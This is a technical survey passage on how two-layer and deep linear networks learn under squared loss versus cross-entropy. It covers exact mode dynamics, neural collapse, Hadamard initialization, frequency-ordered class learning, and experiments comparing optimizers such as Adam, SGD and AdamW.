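A two-layer linear network maps an input $x$ to a learned representation $Hx$ and then to an output $WHx$, where $H$ and $W$ are matrices. The output is linear in $x$, but the gradient for each matrix depends on the other matrix, so the training equations are nonlinear.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved these equations in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. They used the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into modes. Each mode maps one input direction to one output direction, and its singular value is its strength. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and the starting weights line up with the modes of the correlation between inputs and targets. Training then leaves the directions alone and changes only the strengths. For a mode with strength $s$ in the targets, $\beta$ in the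 first layer and $\alpha$ in the second,

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = (s - \alpha\beta)\,\beta, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = (s - \alpha\beta)\,\alpha .$$

No other mode appears in these equations. If $\alpha = \beta$ at the start, the output strength $a = \alpha\beta$ follows

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - a), \qquad a(t) = \frac{s}{1 + \left(\frac{s}{a(0)} - 1\right)e^{-2st}} .$$

This is a sigmoid curve, which grows slowly from a small start, rises rapidly, and levels off at $s$. Suppose two modes have target strengths 3 and 1 and both start at 0.001. The stronger mode reaches half its target at $t = 1.33$ and the weaker one at $t = 3.45$. At $t = 2$, the network has learned 98% of the stronger mode and 5% of the weaker one. A one-layer linear model, in which $da/dt = s - a$, would have learned 86% of each.

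The factor $2a$ is the tangent kernel of the mode, so the kernel grows as the network learns. In general the kernel is $\alpha^2 + \beta^2$, which depends on how the strength is divided between the layers. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) solves the equations for layers of unequal scale. The difference $\lambda = \alpha^2 - \beta^2$ stays constant during training, and the kernel is $\sqrt{\lambda^2 + 4a^2}$. With $\lambda = 10$ and a target of 1, the kernel rises only from 10 to 10.2, so training is lazy and the error decays exponentially even if the output starts near zero.

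The quantity $\lambda$ is conserved for any loss, because the loss enters both equations only through a shared residual. Under cross-entropy, however, $a$ has no finite target. With $\lambda = 10$, the kernel doubles by the time $a$ reaches 8.7 and keeps growing, so imbalance between the layers delays feature learning but does not prevent it.

Real networks do not start with their weights aligned with the targets. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) shows that this matters little under squared loss if the random starting weights are small enough. The weights align with the targets while the output is still tiny, and the network then learns the modes one after another, strongest first.

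### Neural collapse under both losses

In 2020 Papyan, Han and Donoho named neural collapse, a geometry that appears late in the training of image classifiers with cross-entropy. The last-layer features of all training examples in a class converge to one point. The class means, measured from their overall average, have equal lengths and are separated by equal angles that are as wide as possible, so four class means form a regular tetrahedron. The last-layer weights for each class line up with its mean, and the network assigns an input to the class with the nearest mean.

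Han, Papyan and Donoho (2022), in *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss*, found the same four properties under squared loss. They trained three kinds of convolutional network on five image data sets with ten classes each. They left out CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which have more classes, because squared loss needs an extra rescaling there. To study how collapse happens, they split the loss into a part that vanishes when the last layer is the best linear classifier for the current features and a part that remains. The first part became negligible early in training. Within the second part, the term for the arrangement of the class means fell fastest, so the networks spread the classes out before they finished compressing each one.

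The two losses therefore lead to the same arrangement of the training features in these experiments. This arrangement covers only training examples, so two collapsed networks can still make different predictions on new inputs. The effect of the starting weights may also differ between the two losses.

Linear networks show that difference most clearly. For equally frequent classes, collapse means that $K-1$ modes of the logits have equal strength, and so do the features in those modes. Suppose one mode starts with $\lambda = 3$ and the others with $\lambda = 0$. Under squared loss with a target strength of 1, every product $\alpha\beta$ ends at 1, so the logits are correct. The features remain unequal, because the squared feature strength $\beta^2$ ends at 0.30 in the unbalanced mode and 1 in the others. Under cross-entropy the product keeps growing, and the ratio $\beta^2/\alpha^2$ in the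 unbalanced mode rises from 0.09 at a product of 1 to 0.74 at 10 and 0.97 at 100. When all modes have similar strength, the product is also the lead of the correct logit over the others. Ordinary training can reach a lead of 10, but a lead of 100 corresponds to a loss of about $10^{-43}$.

### Hadamard initialization

*Diagonalizing the Softmax* (Garrod et al.) studies the unconstrained features model, which treats the last-layer features of each training example as free parameters, assuming the layers below are flexible enough to produce any features. The model is a two-layer linear network in which each training example has its own input coordinate.

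The cross-entropy residual contains the softmax of the logit matrix, which generally has different singular vectors from the matrix itself, so the residual pushes the weights out of line with the modes they started in. Garrod and colleagues found a set of modes for which this does not happen. They take the directions from a Sylvester–Hadamard matrix, a square table of $+1$s and $-1$s with orthogonal rows. For four classes it is

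$$\Phi = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row raises all logits together, which doesn't change the softmax output. Each of the other rows splits the classes into two halves: classes 1 and 3 against 2 and 4, then 1 and 2 against 3 and 4, then 1 and 4 against 2 and 3. When the logit matrix is a combination of these modes, all its columns contain the same four numbers in different orders. Reordering a column of logits reorders its softmax probabilities in the same way, so the probability matrix has the same pattern and the same modes. The directions of the modes therefore stay fixed during training, as in the squared-loss solution.

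With equal strength in the two layers, and with time and strengths in rescaled units, the strengths of the $K-1$ useful modes follow

$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = a_i\,\frac{\sum_j \Psi_{ij}\, e^{-m_j}}{1 + \sum_j e^{-m_j}}, \qquad m_j = \sum_i \Psi_{ij}\, a_i .$$

The index $j$ runs over the wrong classes, and $m_j$ is the lead of the correct logit over class $j$. The entry $\Psi_{ij}$ is 2 if mode $i$ puts class $j$ in the opposite half from the correct class, and 0 otherwise. Since $e^{-m_j}$ divided by the denominator is the probability of class $j$, the equation reduces to

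$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = 2\,a_i\,q_i ,$$

where $q_i$ is the total probability on the wrong classes that mode $i$ separates from the correct one. Every mode grows for as long as the network makes the errors that the mode can correct. Other modes can correct some of the same errors, so the equations do not separate. Nor does any strength ever fall, whereas under squared loss a mode above its target shrinks.

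### Where the squared-loss curves return

While all the strengths are small, softmax is nearly linear, and Garrod and colleagues show that the equation becomes $da_i/dt = a_i(1 - a_i)$ up to small corrections. This is the squared-loss sigmoid with a target of 1 and a different unit of time. How much of the sigmoid survives depends on the number of classes. If all modes have the same strength $a$, the exact growth rate is

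$$\frac{1}{a}\frac{da}{dt} = \frac{K}{e^{Ka} + K - 1},$$

compared with $1 - a$ for the sigmoid.

| Strength $a$ | Sigmoid | Cross-entropy, 2 classes | Cross-entropy, 8 classes | Cross-entropy, 64 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.000007 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.13 | about $10^{-12}$ |
| 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.003 | about $10^{-26}$ |

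The sigmoid matches cross-entropy training up to about half its height with two classes, but with 64 classes it matches only the initial part of the curve, where both losses give exponential growth. The correct logit leads the others by $Ka$, so with $K = 64$ classes, a strength of $a = 0.1$ already gives a lead of 6.4.

Beyond that point, learning under cross-entropy slows down exponentially. With two classes and a starting value of $a = 0.001$, the lead reaches 2 at $t = 8.7$, 10 at about $t = 1{,}250$, and 20 at about $t = 13$ million. The sigmoid is within 1% of its target by $t = 11.5$.

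### Convergence to neural collapse, with detours

Many combinations of strengths bring the loss to zero as they grow, and collapse is the one in which all are equal. Garrod and colleagues proved that training reaches it from any start in which every strength is positive. They measure the distance from collapse by a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. With $\hat a_i$ as the share of mode $i$ in the total strength, it is

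$$\Delta = -\log(K-1) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_i \log \hat a_i .$$

It is zero when all shares are equal and infinite when any share is zero. Its rate of change is

$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt} = c \sum_{j,k} (m_j - m_k)\left(e^{-m_j} - e^{-m_k}\right), \qquad c > 0 .$$

In every term, the class with the larger lead has the smaller exponential, so the two brackets have opposite signs and the sum is never positive. The sum is zero only when all the leads are equal, which requires equal strengths. Because $\Delta$ never increases, no mode's share can shrink to zero.

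Other measures may not improve steadily even when this one converges. A common alternative is the squared distance $M = \frac12\sum_i(\hat a_i - \frac{1}{K-1})^2$. With two classes, $M$ is always zero because there is only one mode. With four classes, $M$ falls throughout training, but with eight or more, Garrod and colleagues found starting points from which it rises.

In the main example, the strengths of the seven modes start at $(1,1,1,1,0.001,0.001,0.001)$. The three weak modes are too small to affect the logits, so training first finds the best proportions for the other four. When those four are equal, only one of them separates the correct class from a certain wrong class, so the lead over that class is 2, while the leads over the others are 4 or 6. Training strengthens that mode until the proportions are $(1,1,1,2)$. This raises the smallest lead, relative to the total strength, from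 0.5 to 0.8, compared with 1.14 at collapse. The shares become less equal, so $M$ rises from 0.054 to 0.069.

The weak modes eventually catch up, because they correct more of the remaining errors and grow at twice the relative rate of the strong ones. But they start so far behind that by the time they catch up, the strong modes have reached a strength of several hundred and the loss is below about $10^{-500}$. Garrod and colleagues could follow the run to collapse only by dividing the gradient by its length, which removes the exponential slowdown.

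Other measures can also rise, but at different class counts. The ratio of the largest to the smallest strength falls steadily with up to eight classes but can rise with sixteen. Squared loss doesn't produce these increases, because each mode approaches its own target independently of the others. A one-layer model doesn't produce them either. When Garrod and colleagues trained the logits directly under cross-entropy, $M$ always fell. The increases require both the softmax, which makes the modes compete, and the second layer, which makes a weak mode grow slowly.

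### Why small random starts hide the difference

In experiments, the unconstrained features model converges steadily from random weights. While the logits are near zero, every class has probability of about $1/K$, so the residual stays close to the labels minus $1/K$. Its $K-1$ nonzero modes all have the same strength. Both layers grow exponentially along these modes at the same rate, and any component outside them becomes relatively small. Squared loss gives the same early growth, apart from one extra mode that raises all the logits together.

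Garrod and colleagues proved that a small Gaussian initialization leads to nearly equal strengths if the hidden layer is wide. The strengths have the same spread as the eigenvalues of a random matrix. With many classes and a hidden layer a hundred times wider than the number of classes, those eigenvalues lie between about 0.8 and 1.2, so starting strengths like $(1,1,1,1,0.001,0.001,0.001)$ are extremely unlikely. With a hidden layer only as wide as the number of classes, some eigenvalues are close to zero, and very unequal strengths are more likely.

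They also proved that $M$ falls once it is small enough, but the threshold is low. For eight classes it is the smaller of $1/512$ and $1/(9216\,S^2)$, where $S$ is the total strength, so the guarantee covers a smaller range of $M$ as the logits grow.

In simulations with four classes and tiny random weights, the loss stayed flat for about a thousand steps while the modes aligned, then dropped as their strengths grew. These runs looked like runs from a Hadamard start with the same strengths, but the match was worse with 8 and 16 classes. Under squared loss, by contrast, runs that start with aligned modes usually predict runs from small random weights very accurately. The Hadamard equations are therefore more useful for showing what can happen under cross-entropy than for predicting the exact timing of an ordinary run.

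### How far the restrictions matter

The exact equations require the number of classes $K$ to be a power of two. This restriction matters on routes where the useful modes differ in strength, and matters least on the route that training tends to follow from a random start. If all the useful modes have equal strength, every wrong class has the same probability by symmetry, so the modes remain equal for any $K$ and the growth-rate formula in the table holds without a Hadamard matrix.

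The assumption of balanced classes matters more. In the squared-loss version of the model, a class with $R$ times as many examples as another has a target strength $\sqrt R$ times as large, so the network learns it about $\sqrt R$ times as fast. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) analyse this case in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*. Giving each rare-class example $\sqrt R$ times the weight in the loss makes the speeds equal. Under cross-entropy, imbalance also changes the endpoint, so the result that the class means are equally spaced applies to balanced data. Hong and Ling (2023) prove in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* that, with a penalty on the features and weights, the rare classes merge with one another once the imbalance passes a sharp threshold.

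Earlier proofs of collapse under cross-entropy relied on such a penalty or analysed only the limit of infinitely long training. Garrod and colleagues show that gradient descent leads to collapse without a penalty. A penalty would also cut off the exponentially slow stage, so the longest detours occur only without one.

### What depth adds

In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Garrod and colleagues extend the Hadamard equations to a linear network with $L + 1$ weight matrices, counting the free features as one:

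$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = 2\,q_i\,a_i^{\,2L/(L+1)} .$$

For $L = 1$ the exponent is 1 and the equation reduces to the two-layer one. For larger $L$ the exponent exceeds 1, so stronger modes have higher relative growth rates. With four matrices, a mode four times as strong as another has twice the relative growth rate while the logits are small. Small initial differences therefore widen, and some modes can stay negligible.

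Nearby training paths converge toward collapse only when the total strength exceeds $\frac{L-1}{L+1}(K-1)$. With eight classes and four matrices, this threshold corresponds to a correct logit 4 above the others and a probability of about 89% for the correct class. Below the threshold, training pushes unequal modes further apart. The divergence $\Delta$ could only fall in the two-layer model, but in deeper models it can grow without limit.

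Under squared loss, $a_i$ changes at a rate proportional to the same power of $a_i$ times its distance from the target. A mode that falls behind still has its own residual, so it eventually reaches its target if it starts above zero. Low-rank solutions, in which only some modes are active, are therefore temporary under squared loss without a penalty, but they can be the endpoint under cross-entropy.

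This happens because, for the same total size of each matrix, concentrating it in $r$ modes gives a larger product than spreading it over all $K-1$. With ten classes and four matrices, the logits at collapse are about a tenth as large as those of a solution with two equal modes. Larger logits lower the loss even though the classes lie closer together in angle. Garrod and colleagues prove that collapse is not the best solution with three matrices and six or more classes, or with four or more of each, although it remains a local optimum. As the number of matrices goes to infinity, the best of the symmetric arrangements they consider puts the class means at the corners of a regular polygon in a plane.

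Width has the opposite effect, because random starting weights in wide layers again make the modes grow at nearly equal rates at first. Garrod and colleagues tested both effects on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by attaching nonlinear output layers of various depths and widths to a 20-layer residual network. Deeper output stacks gave logits with fewer active modes, and wider ones generally gave more. The effect of depth was stronger on MNIST, where networks with fewer active modes also tended to classify new images worse.

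Depth need not harm collapse. *CÆNL* (2026), in its review of earlier work, reports that collapse is approximately optimal in certain residual networks and transformers trained with a penalty, and that the approximation improves with depth.

### Learning classes in order of frequency

Language models face thousands of classes with very unequal frequencies. Tsiolis and colleagues model this case with a linear classifier, which learns no features but has a solution for the whole loss curve. The $i$-th most common class has a frequency $\pi_i$ proportional to $i^{-\gamma}$, and each class has its own input direction. Without noise, the probability $p$ of the correct class for inputs of class $i$ obeys

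$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{K}{K-1}\,\pi_i\, p\,(1-p)^2, \qquad p(0) = \frac1K .$$

At first, $p$ grows exponentially from $1/K$, which is why the learning time is of order $(\log K)/\pi_i$. For a thousand classes, $p$ reaches $\frac12$ at about $7.9/\pi_i$ with cross-entropy, compared with $1{,}020/\pi_i$ for squared loss on the probabilities. With squared loss on the logits, the correct logit is halfway to its target at about $0.69/\pi_i$. Changing the step size would rescale these times, but all three are proportional to $1/\pi_i$, so the model learns the classes in the same order and with the same relative delays under each loss.

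The overall loss combines these curves. Suppose $\gamma > 1$. At time $t$ under cross-entropy, the classes still to be learned are those with frequencies below about $(\log K)/t$. Each of them costs about $\log K$ per example, and their combined frequency shrinks as a power of $t$. The loss is therefore about

$$(\log K)^{2 - 1/\gamma}\; t^{-(1 - 1/\gamma)} .$$

Once the model has learned every class, the remaining error $1-p$ of class $i$ is about $1/(\pi_i t)$. Each class's error is weighted by its frequency $\pi_i$, so each class contributes about $1/t$ to the loss, however rare it is, and the total loss over $K$ classes falls as $K/t$.

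| Stage, for $\gamma$ between 1 and 2 | Cross-entropy | Squared loss on logits | Squared loss on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial plateau lasts until about | $\log K$ | 1 | $K$ |
| Loss then falls as | $t^{-(1-1/\gamma)}$ | $t^{-(1-1/\gamma)}$ | $t^{-(1-1/\gamma)}$ |
| Model learns the rarest class at about | $K^\gamma \log K$ | $K^\gamma$ | $K^{1+\gamma}$ |
| Loss afterwards falls as | $1/t$ | an exponential | $t^{-1/2}$ |

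The table gives orders of magnitude. The last column describes a model trained with squared loss on the probabilities and evaluated with cross-entropy. The column for squared loss on the logits uses the squared loss itself, because those logits do not define comparable probabilities. In the middle stage all three losses have the same exponent, and with $\gamma = 1.5$, halving the loss takes eight times as long under each of them. In this model, a scaling exponent from squared-loss theory carries over to cross-entropy, but the length of the plateau and the final approach to zero do not.

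Results about limited model size carry over less directly from regression to classification. Theories of linear regression often limit a model by projecting its inputs onto $m$ random directions. In classification, this projection barely limits the model, because the class means remain distinguishable once $m$ exceeds roughly $\log K$. Tsiolis and colleagues instead kept only the directions of the $m$ most frequent classes. This added a term of $m^{-(\gamma-1)}\log K$ to the loss, with the same exponent as in regression.

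The results for the middle and late stages hold only if the inputs are nearly noise-free. With noise of size $\sigma$ around each class mean, the proofs cover training up to a time of order $1/\sigma$, and the model may not have learned the rare classes by then. Within that limit, stochastic gradient descent on one fresh example at a time follows the same curve if its steps are small enough.

Tsiolis and colleagues tested the predicted learning times on ImageNet. They resampled the thousand classes so that their frequencies followed a power law, then trained a linear classifier with cross-entropy on fixed features from an 18-layer residual network. They recorded when the average probability of each class on test images rose above 0.1 and stayed there. The classifier learned frequent classes first for all four values of $\gamma$ between 1.25 and 2. The learning time grew approximately as $((\log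 K)/\pi_i)^{1.17}$, slightly steeper than the predicted power of 1, so a class 100 times rarer took about 215 times as long. They trained no squared-loss classifier, so the results support the predicted order of learning under cross-entropy but do not test the predicted differences between the losses.

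## Experiments that vary initialization and optimizer under both losses

Nonnenmacher and colleagues tested their theorems on small image tasks, nearly always with squared loss. Their belief that initialization and optimizer have the same effects under cross-entropy is based on one plot, which repeats a test with that loss. Later experiments on optimizers mostly use cross-entropy alone, and many measure how fast a network learns rather than which solution it reaches.

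### The squared-loss experiments

Nonnenmacher and colleagues trained fully connected ReLU networks with one or two hidden layers. Their main tests use 100 training images and 100 test images of handwritten zeros and ones from MNIST, and a second set of runs uses two classes of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. They stopped each run when the training loss fell below $10^{-5}$ and averaged over 10 random initializations. For gradient descent, they set the step size from the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel. For AdaGrad and Adam, they used the largest step size at which the training loss still fell at every step.

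| What varies | Images | Network | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialization scale $\sigma$ | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | One or two hidden layers | Squared |
| Gradient descent, AdaGrad or Adam | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | One or two hidden layers, several widths | Squared |
| Batch size, with and without AdaGrad | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | One hidden layer, several widths | Squared |
| Optimizer, $\sigma$ and number of training images | MNIST | Small fully connected network | Squared, then cross-entropy |
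| Optimizer, $\sigma$ and number of training images | CIFAR-10, airplanes and automobiles | ResNet-20 | Squared |

The initialization test used networks with one hidden layer of 4,000 units and with two of 2,000. At small $\sigma$ the test error was close to that of the minimum-norm interpolator. At larger $\sigma$ it grew roughly as $\sigma^4$ with one hidden layer and $\sigma^6$ with two, as the theorem predicts, so doubling $\sigma$ multiplies the added error by about 16 or 64. The networks stayed close to their linearized versions, so this test checks the theorem where its assumptions hold.

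Gradient descent gave a lower test error than AdaGrad or Adam at the same training loss, across a range of widths. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) gave essentially the same test error as full-data gradient descent for a wide range of batch sizes, whether or not the training images were in random order. AdaGrad's test error changed with the batch size. The pattern was the same on Fashion-MNIST, with larger errors throughout.

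Nonnenmacher and colleagues also measured how far apart the networks' outputs were on the 100 test images, because two networks can have equal test error and still disagree about individual images. Of their measurements, this one tests most directly whether two procedures reach the same solution. The SGD outputs were very close to those of gradient descent, while the AdaGrad and Adam outputs were much further away.

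The size of the gap between optimizers is less certain than its existence. Under squared loss, the endpoint of gradient descent does not depend on the step size, but the endpoint of an adaptive method can, so a different step-size rule for AdaGrad might have widened or narrowed the gap. Images of zeros and ones are also easy to tell apart, and the test error here is the squared distance from the label, which can grow a good deal before any image changes class.

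### The cross-entropy test

Nonnenmacher and colleagues also ran two experiments in settings the theorems don't cover, with the same stopping rule and 5 repetitions per setting. In the first, they trained the small MNIST network with cross-entropy instead of squared loss, varying the optimizer (gradient descent, SGD or AdaGrad), the initialization scale and the number of training images. In the second, they trained a ResNet-20, a 20-layer residual network, with squared loss to tell airplanes from automobiles. They report effects comparable to those of the main tests in both experiments, but neither tests the combination practitioners use, a modern architecture with cross-entropy.

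With two classes, cross-entropy is the logistic loss on a single logit. The experiment therefore leaves out the competition between classes that softmax introduces, which caused the detours on the way to neural collapse in the model of Garrod and colleagues. The cross-entropy results also cover only test performance, since distances between outputs were measured only in the squared-loss experiments.

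### What a loss of $10^{-5}$ means under each loss

Under squared loss, an average loss of $10^{-5}$ puts a typical training output within 0.0045 of its target. With 100 examples, no output can be more than 0.045 from its target. All runs therefore end with practically the same training outputs, and any large difference on test images comes from how the networks behave between the training points. Nonnenmacher and colleagues chose the threshold so that further training would hardly change the test error.

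Under logistic loss, the same average corresponds to a typical output of about 11.5 on the correct side. With 100 examples, the smallest output is at least 6.9, but the largest has no upper limit. Two positive examples with outputs of 11.5 and 11.5 have about the same average loss as two with outputs of 10.8 and 30. Two optimizers that stop at the same training loss can therefore produce different outputs on the training images, which may be part of the reason they differ on new images.

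Under logistic loss, a model also keeps changing after its loss reaches the threshold. In the two-weight model, the starting weights still accounted for 18% of the test output at a loss of $10^{-5}$. Training to $10^{-10}$ would reduce that share to about 10%, but would take roughly 100,000 times as long.

The cross-entropy plot is thus good evidence that initialization and optimizer affect a small two-class network at loss values reachable in practice. It doesn't show whether these effects last or fade slowly. It also can't show that the effects are equally large under the two losses, since the same starting weights matter less when the outputs are ten times bigger.

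### Experiments that change only the loss

In *The Accuracy Well*, Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026) compared the two losses on all ten MNIST digits while varying the initialization scale. Their network has one hidden layer of 8,192 ReLU units and no biases. They scaled the same random weights by 0.1, 0.01 or 0.0001, where the usual scale is about 1, and trained for 10,000 steps of SGD. They used the same learning rate, batch size and image order under both losses.

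At small scales, training accuracy rose early, fell sharply, and recovered only much later under both losses. The early rise came while the loss had barely changed, which is possible because accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, not on its size. At the largest scale, accuracy rose more steadily. Five more cross-entropy runs with different random seeds all showed the rise, fall and recovery.

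For linear networks trained with squared loss, Gusev and colleagues trace the fall to modes that grow at different speeds. At first, the tiny output is a mixture of many modes and ranks the classes well. The strongest modes then outgrow the rest, and the network cannot tell some classes apart until the weaker modes catch up. They do not claim that this explains the fall in ReLU networks. In a squared-loss run of a ReLU network, they found that near the bottom of the fall, the network assigned almost all test images to very few classes, and a much smaller share of its hidden units helped tell the classes apart.

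While the logits are small, the two losses should agree, but only in the path of training. Gusev and colleagues did not compare the networks' final outputs on new images.

The shared learning rate also limits what one can conclude from the timing. Their squared loss has no factor of $\frac12$, so near zero the part of its gradient that distinguishes the classes is twice the size of the cross-entropy gradient, and the squared-loss network takes steps about twice as large. They also tested the effect of biases only with squared loss. A trainable bias on each output removed the pronounced fall, and many ordinary classifiers have such biases.

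They saw the same rise and fall with cross-entropy in a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, on both training and test images. The optimizer comparison also used only cross-entropy. Accuracy fell and recovered with SGD, with and without momentum, and fell less with Adam. Adam's learning rate was a thousand times smaller than SGD's, and they did not attribute the difference to the optimizers themselves.

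Garrod and colleagues varied the scale of the initial weights in their model with free features, trained with cross-entropy. Most of their runs started from weights shrunk by a factor of about 400. With weights of ordinary size, the flat early stage was shorter, about 500 steps, and the strengths of the modes equalized about as well as with small weights. But the components outside those modes shrank much more slowly, so the larger initial weights visibly affected the logits while barely changing the usual measures of collapse.

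### Learning rates in comparisons of the two losses

*Arithmetic-Mean μP for Modern Architectures* (2025) reports that, on a logarithmic plot against depth, the best learning rates for the two losses fall on nearly parallel lines, one above the other. Squared-loss theory therefore correctly predicts how the rate should change with depth under cross-entropy, but not the rate itself. Using the same rate for both losses would put one of them at a disadvantage, which could decide the result of a comparison.

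*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) compares cross-entropy and squared loss under two rules for setting a network's starting weights and learning rates as its width grows. Under the standard rule, cross-entropy remains stable at much larger learning rates than squared loss. These larger rates let wide networks keep learning features, and cross-entropy clearly outperforms squared loss. Under μP (maximal update parameterization), which scales the weights and learning rates so that wide networks keep learning features, cross-entropy's advantage largely disappears.

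The parameterization includes the initialization scale, so this experiment varies initialization together with the learning rate under both losses. It measures performance and doesn't identify the solution that training reaches. Still, it is a reason for caution about experiments in which cross-entropy beats squared loss at a single setting, because cross-entropy may have done better only by tolerating larger steps.

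### Adam's speed on rare classes

Adam trains language models faster than SGD. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, attribute much of this gap to word frequencies. By Zipf's law, the $k$-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to $1/k$, so rare words together make up a large part of any text.

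One experiment trained GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model, on Wikipedia text and sorted the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the data. After 15,000 steps of SGD, the loss on the rarest group was still higher than at the start of training. Adam lowered the loss on every group.

To show that the frequencies caused this, they built an unbalanced version of MNIST. Half of its images are ordinary digits in 10 classes with about 5,000 images each. The other half are copies of digits with a small barcode in the corner, forming 10,240 new classes with 5 images each. Full-data gradient descent made almost no progress on the barcoded half, while Adam learned both halves. When they trained on the barcoded images alone, where all classes are equally frequent, both optimizers reached negligible error within 200 steps. The difficulty therefore came from the imbalance,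 not the barcodes. Mini-batch noise played no part, since gradient descent used all the data at every step.

A residual network gave a similar result on about 10,000 ImageNet images. SGD and Adam performed alike when the classes were equally frequent, but Adam did better when the frequency of class $k$ was proportional to $1/k$. Weighting each class's loss by $1/\sqrt{\pi_k}$, where $\pi_k$ is the class's frequency, consistently helped SGD. Using only the sign of each gradient entry worked about as well as Adam, but rescaling the whole gradient to a fixed length helped less.

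Kunstner and colleagues used a quadratic only as an illustration and did not train any network with squared loss. In the quadratic, each class has its own weight, and gradient descent shrinks each weight's error independently, at a rate proportional to the class's frequency. The step size can't go far above $1/\pi_1$, where $\pi_1$ is the frequency of the most common class, or that class becomes unstable. At $1/\pi_1$, the most common class reaches its minimum in one step, while the thousandth most common takes about 700 steps to get halfway. Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount and doesn't have this problem.

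For cross-entropy, they analysed a linear model with one input direction per class, as Tsiolis and colleagues later did. Gradient descent lowers the loss on class $k$ as $1/(\pi_k t)$, where $\pi_k$ is the class's frequency, but sign descent lowers it exponentially, at a rate that does not depend on $\pi_k$. The result requires inputs of the same class to resemble one another. If all the inputs are orthogonal, gradient descent learns each example separately and learns rare classes no more slowly than common ones.

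Kunstner and Bach (2025) analyze squared-loss training in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*. A bigram model predicts the next token from the current token alone. When the vocabulary has $d$ tokens whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, gradient descent needs on the order of $d^{1-\varepsilon}$ steps to reduce the excess loss to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its starting value. For sign descent with a well-chosen step size, the number of steps grows only as $\sqrt d$. They estimate that sign descent is a hundred times faster at common vocabulary sizes. In runs on web text with vocabularies of up to 32,000 tokens, the number of steps grew as predicted.

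The optimizers differ here only in speed. Every token occurs in the data, so the squared-loss problem has a single solution, in which the weights are the observed frequencies of each next token. Any optimizer that converges reaches this solution. The ranking of the optimizers also depends on the data. If the frequencies fall faster than $1/k$, gradient descent no longer needs more steps for larger vocabularies, while sign descent still does.

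Rare classes thus slow gradient descent under both losses, though the evidence comes from two separate studies rather than one experiment that changes only the loss. Kunstner and colleagues also found that gradient descent eventually fits the rare classes in their linear model. They tuned each optimizer's step size by grid search on the training loss, so a badly chosen step size does not explain the gap between optimizers. Because they compared training losses after a fixed number of steps, their experiments do not show whether Adam and SGD would end at different solutions.

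### Other causes of the speed gap

Class imbalance does not fully explain the gap between Adam and SGD. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap* (Zhang, Islamov and colleagues, 2026) tuned the learning rate and momentum of both optimizers for each combination of data, architecture and batch size, then compared their training losses after a fixed amount of data.

SGD ended with a loss about 11% higher than Adam's on human DNA split into single letters. This vocabulary has five symbols, which are nearly equally frequent except for the rare marker for unread positions. The gap also appeared in a regression task, where a network trained on absolute error to predict a chemical property of molecules ended about 20% worse with SGD. The gap can therefore occur without cross-entropy or softmax outputs, although absolute error is not squared loss either.

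Class imbalance also does not guarantee a gap between Adam and SGD. Zhang and colleagues reproduced the earlier result on an unbalanced version of ImageNet with a vision transformer, where Adam's training loss was 0.183 lower than SGD's. After they updated the architecture and clipped the gradient norm, the difference fell to 0.012. In most of their settings, SGD did better at small batch sizes and Adam at large ones, and the batch size at which Adam overtook SGD depended on both the data and the architecture.

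One of their experiments helps separate how fast an optimizer trains from what solution it reaches. They trained a language model with repeated passes over 10 million tokens of children's stories. SGD was slower than Adam, but both brought the training loss close to zero. When they trained on a billion tokens of web text in a single pass, SGD ended with a clearly higher loss than Adam.

In the single-pass case, no run gets near a minimum, so comparing models at equal training steps mixes differences in training speed with any difference in the solution. Separating the two would require training the SGD model for longer, until the losses match. The losses do become close in the repeated-training case, but Zhang and colleagues compared only the losses there, not the two models' predictions.

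### Optimizers that leave a network in a different state

In *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case that the optimizer changes the trained network. They trained two kinds of convolutional network with cross-entropy on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using six optimizers and many values of learning rate, momentum and weight decay. The main experiment has 3,888 runs of 200 epochs each, and they discarded runs that did not fit the training data well.

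SGD and Adam produced neural collapse, and AdamW did not. For a 9-layer residual network on Fashion-MNIST, the measure of feature variation within classes ended at 0.05 with SGD, 0.04 with Adam and 0.20 with AdamW. The measure of how unequally the class means are spaced ended at 0.29, 0.29 and 0.54, respectively. All three networks had almost no training errors.

Adam and AdamW differ only in how they apply weight decay. Adam adds the decay term $\lambda\theta$ to the gradient and rescales the sum, and AdamW rescales the gradient alone and then shrinks the weights directly. Suppose that the scaling matrix $D$ has settled at a fixed value. Training can then stop only where

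$$D\,(\nabla\mathcal L + \lambda\theta) = 0 \ \text{ for Adam}, \qquad D\,\nabla\mathcal L + \lambda\theta = 0 \ \text{ for AdamW}.$$

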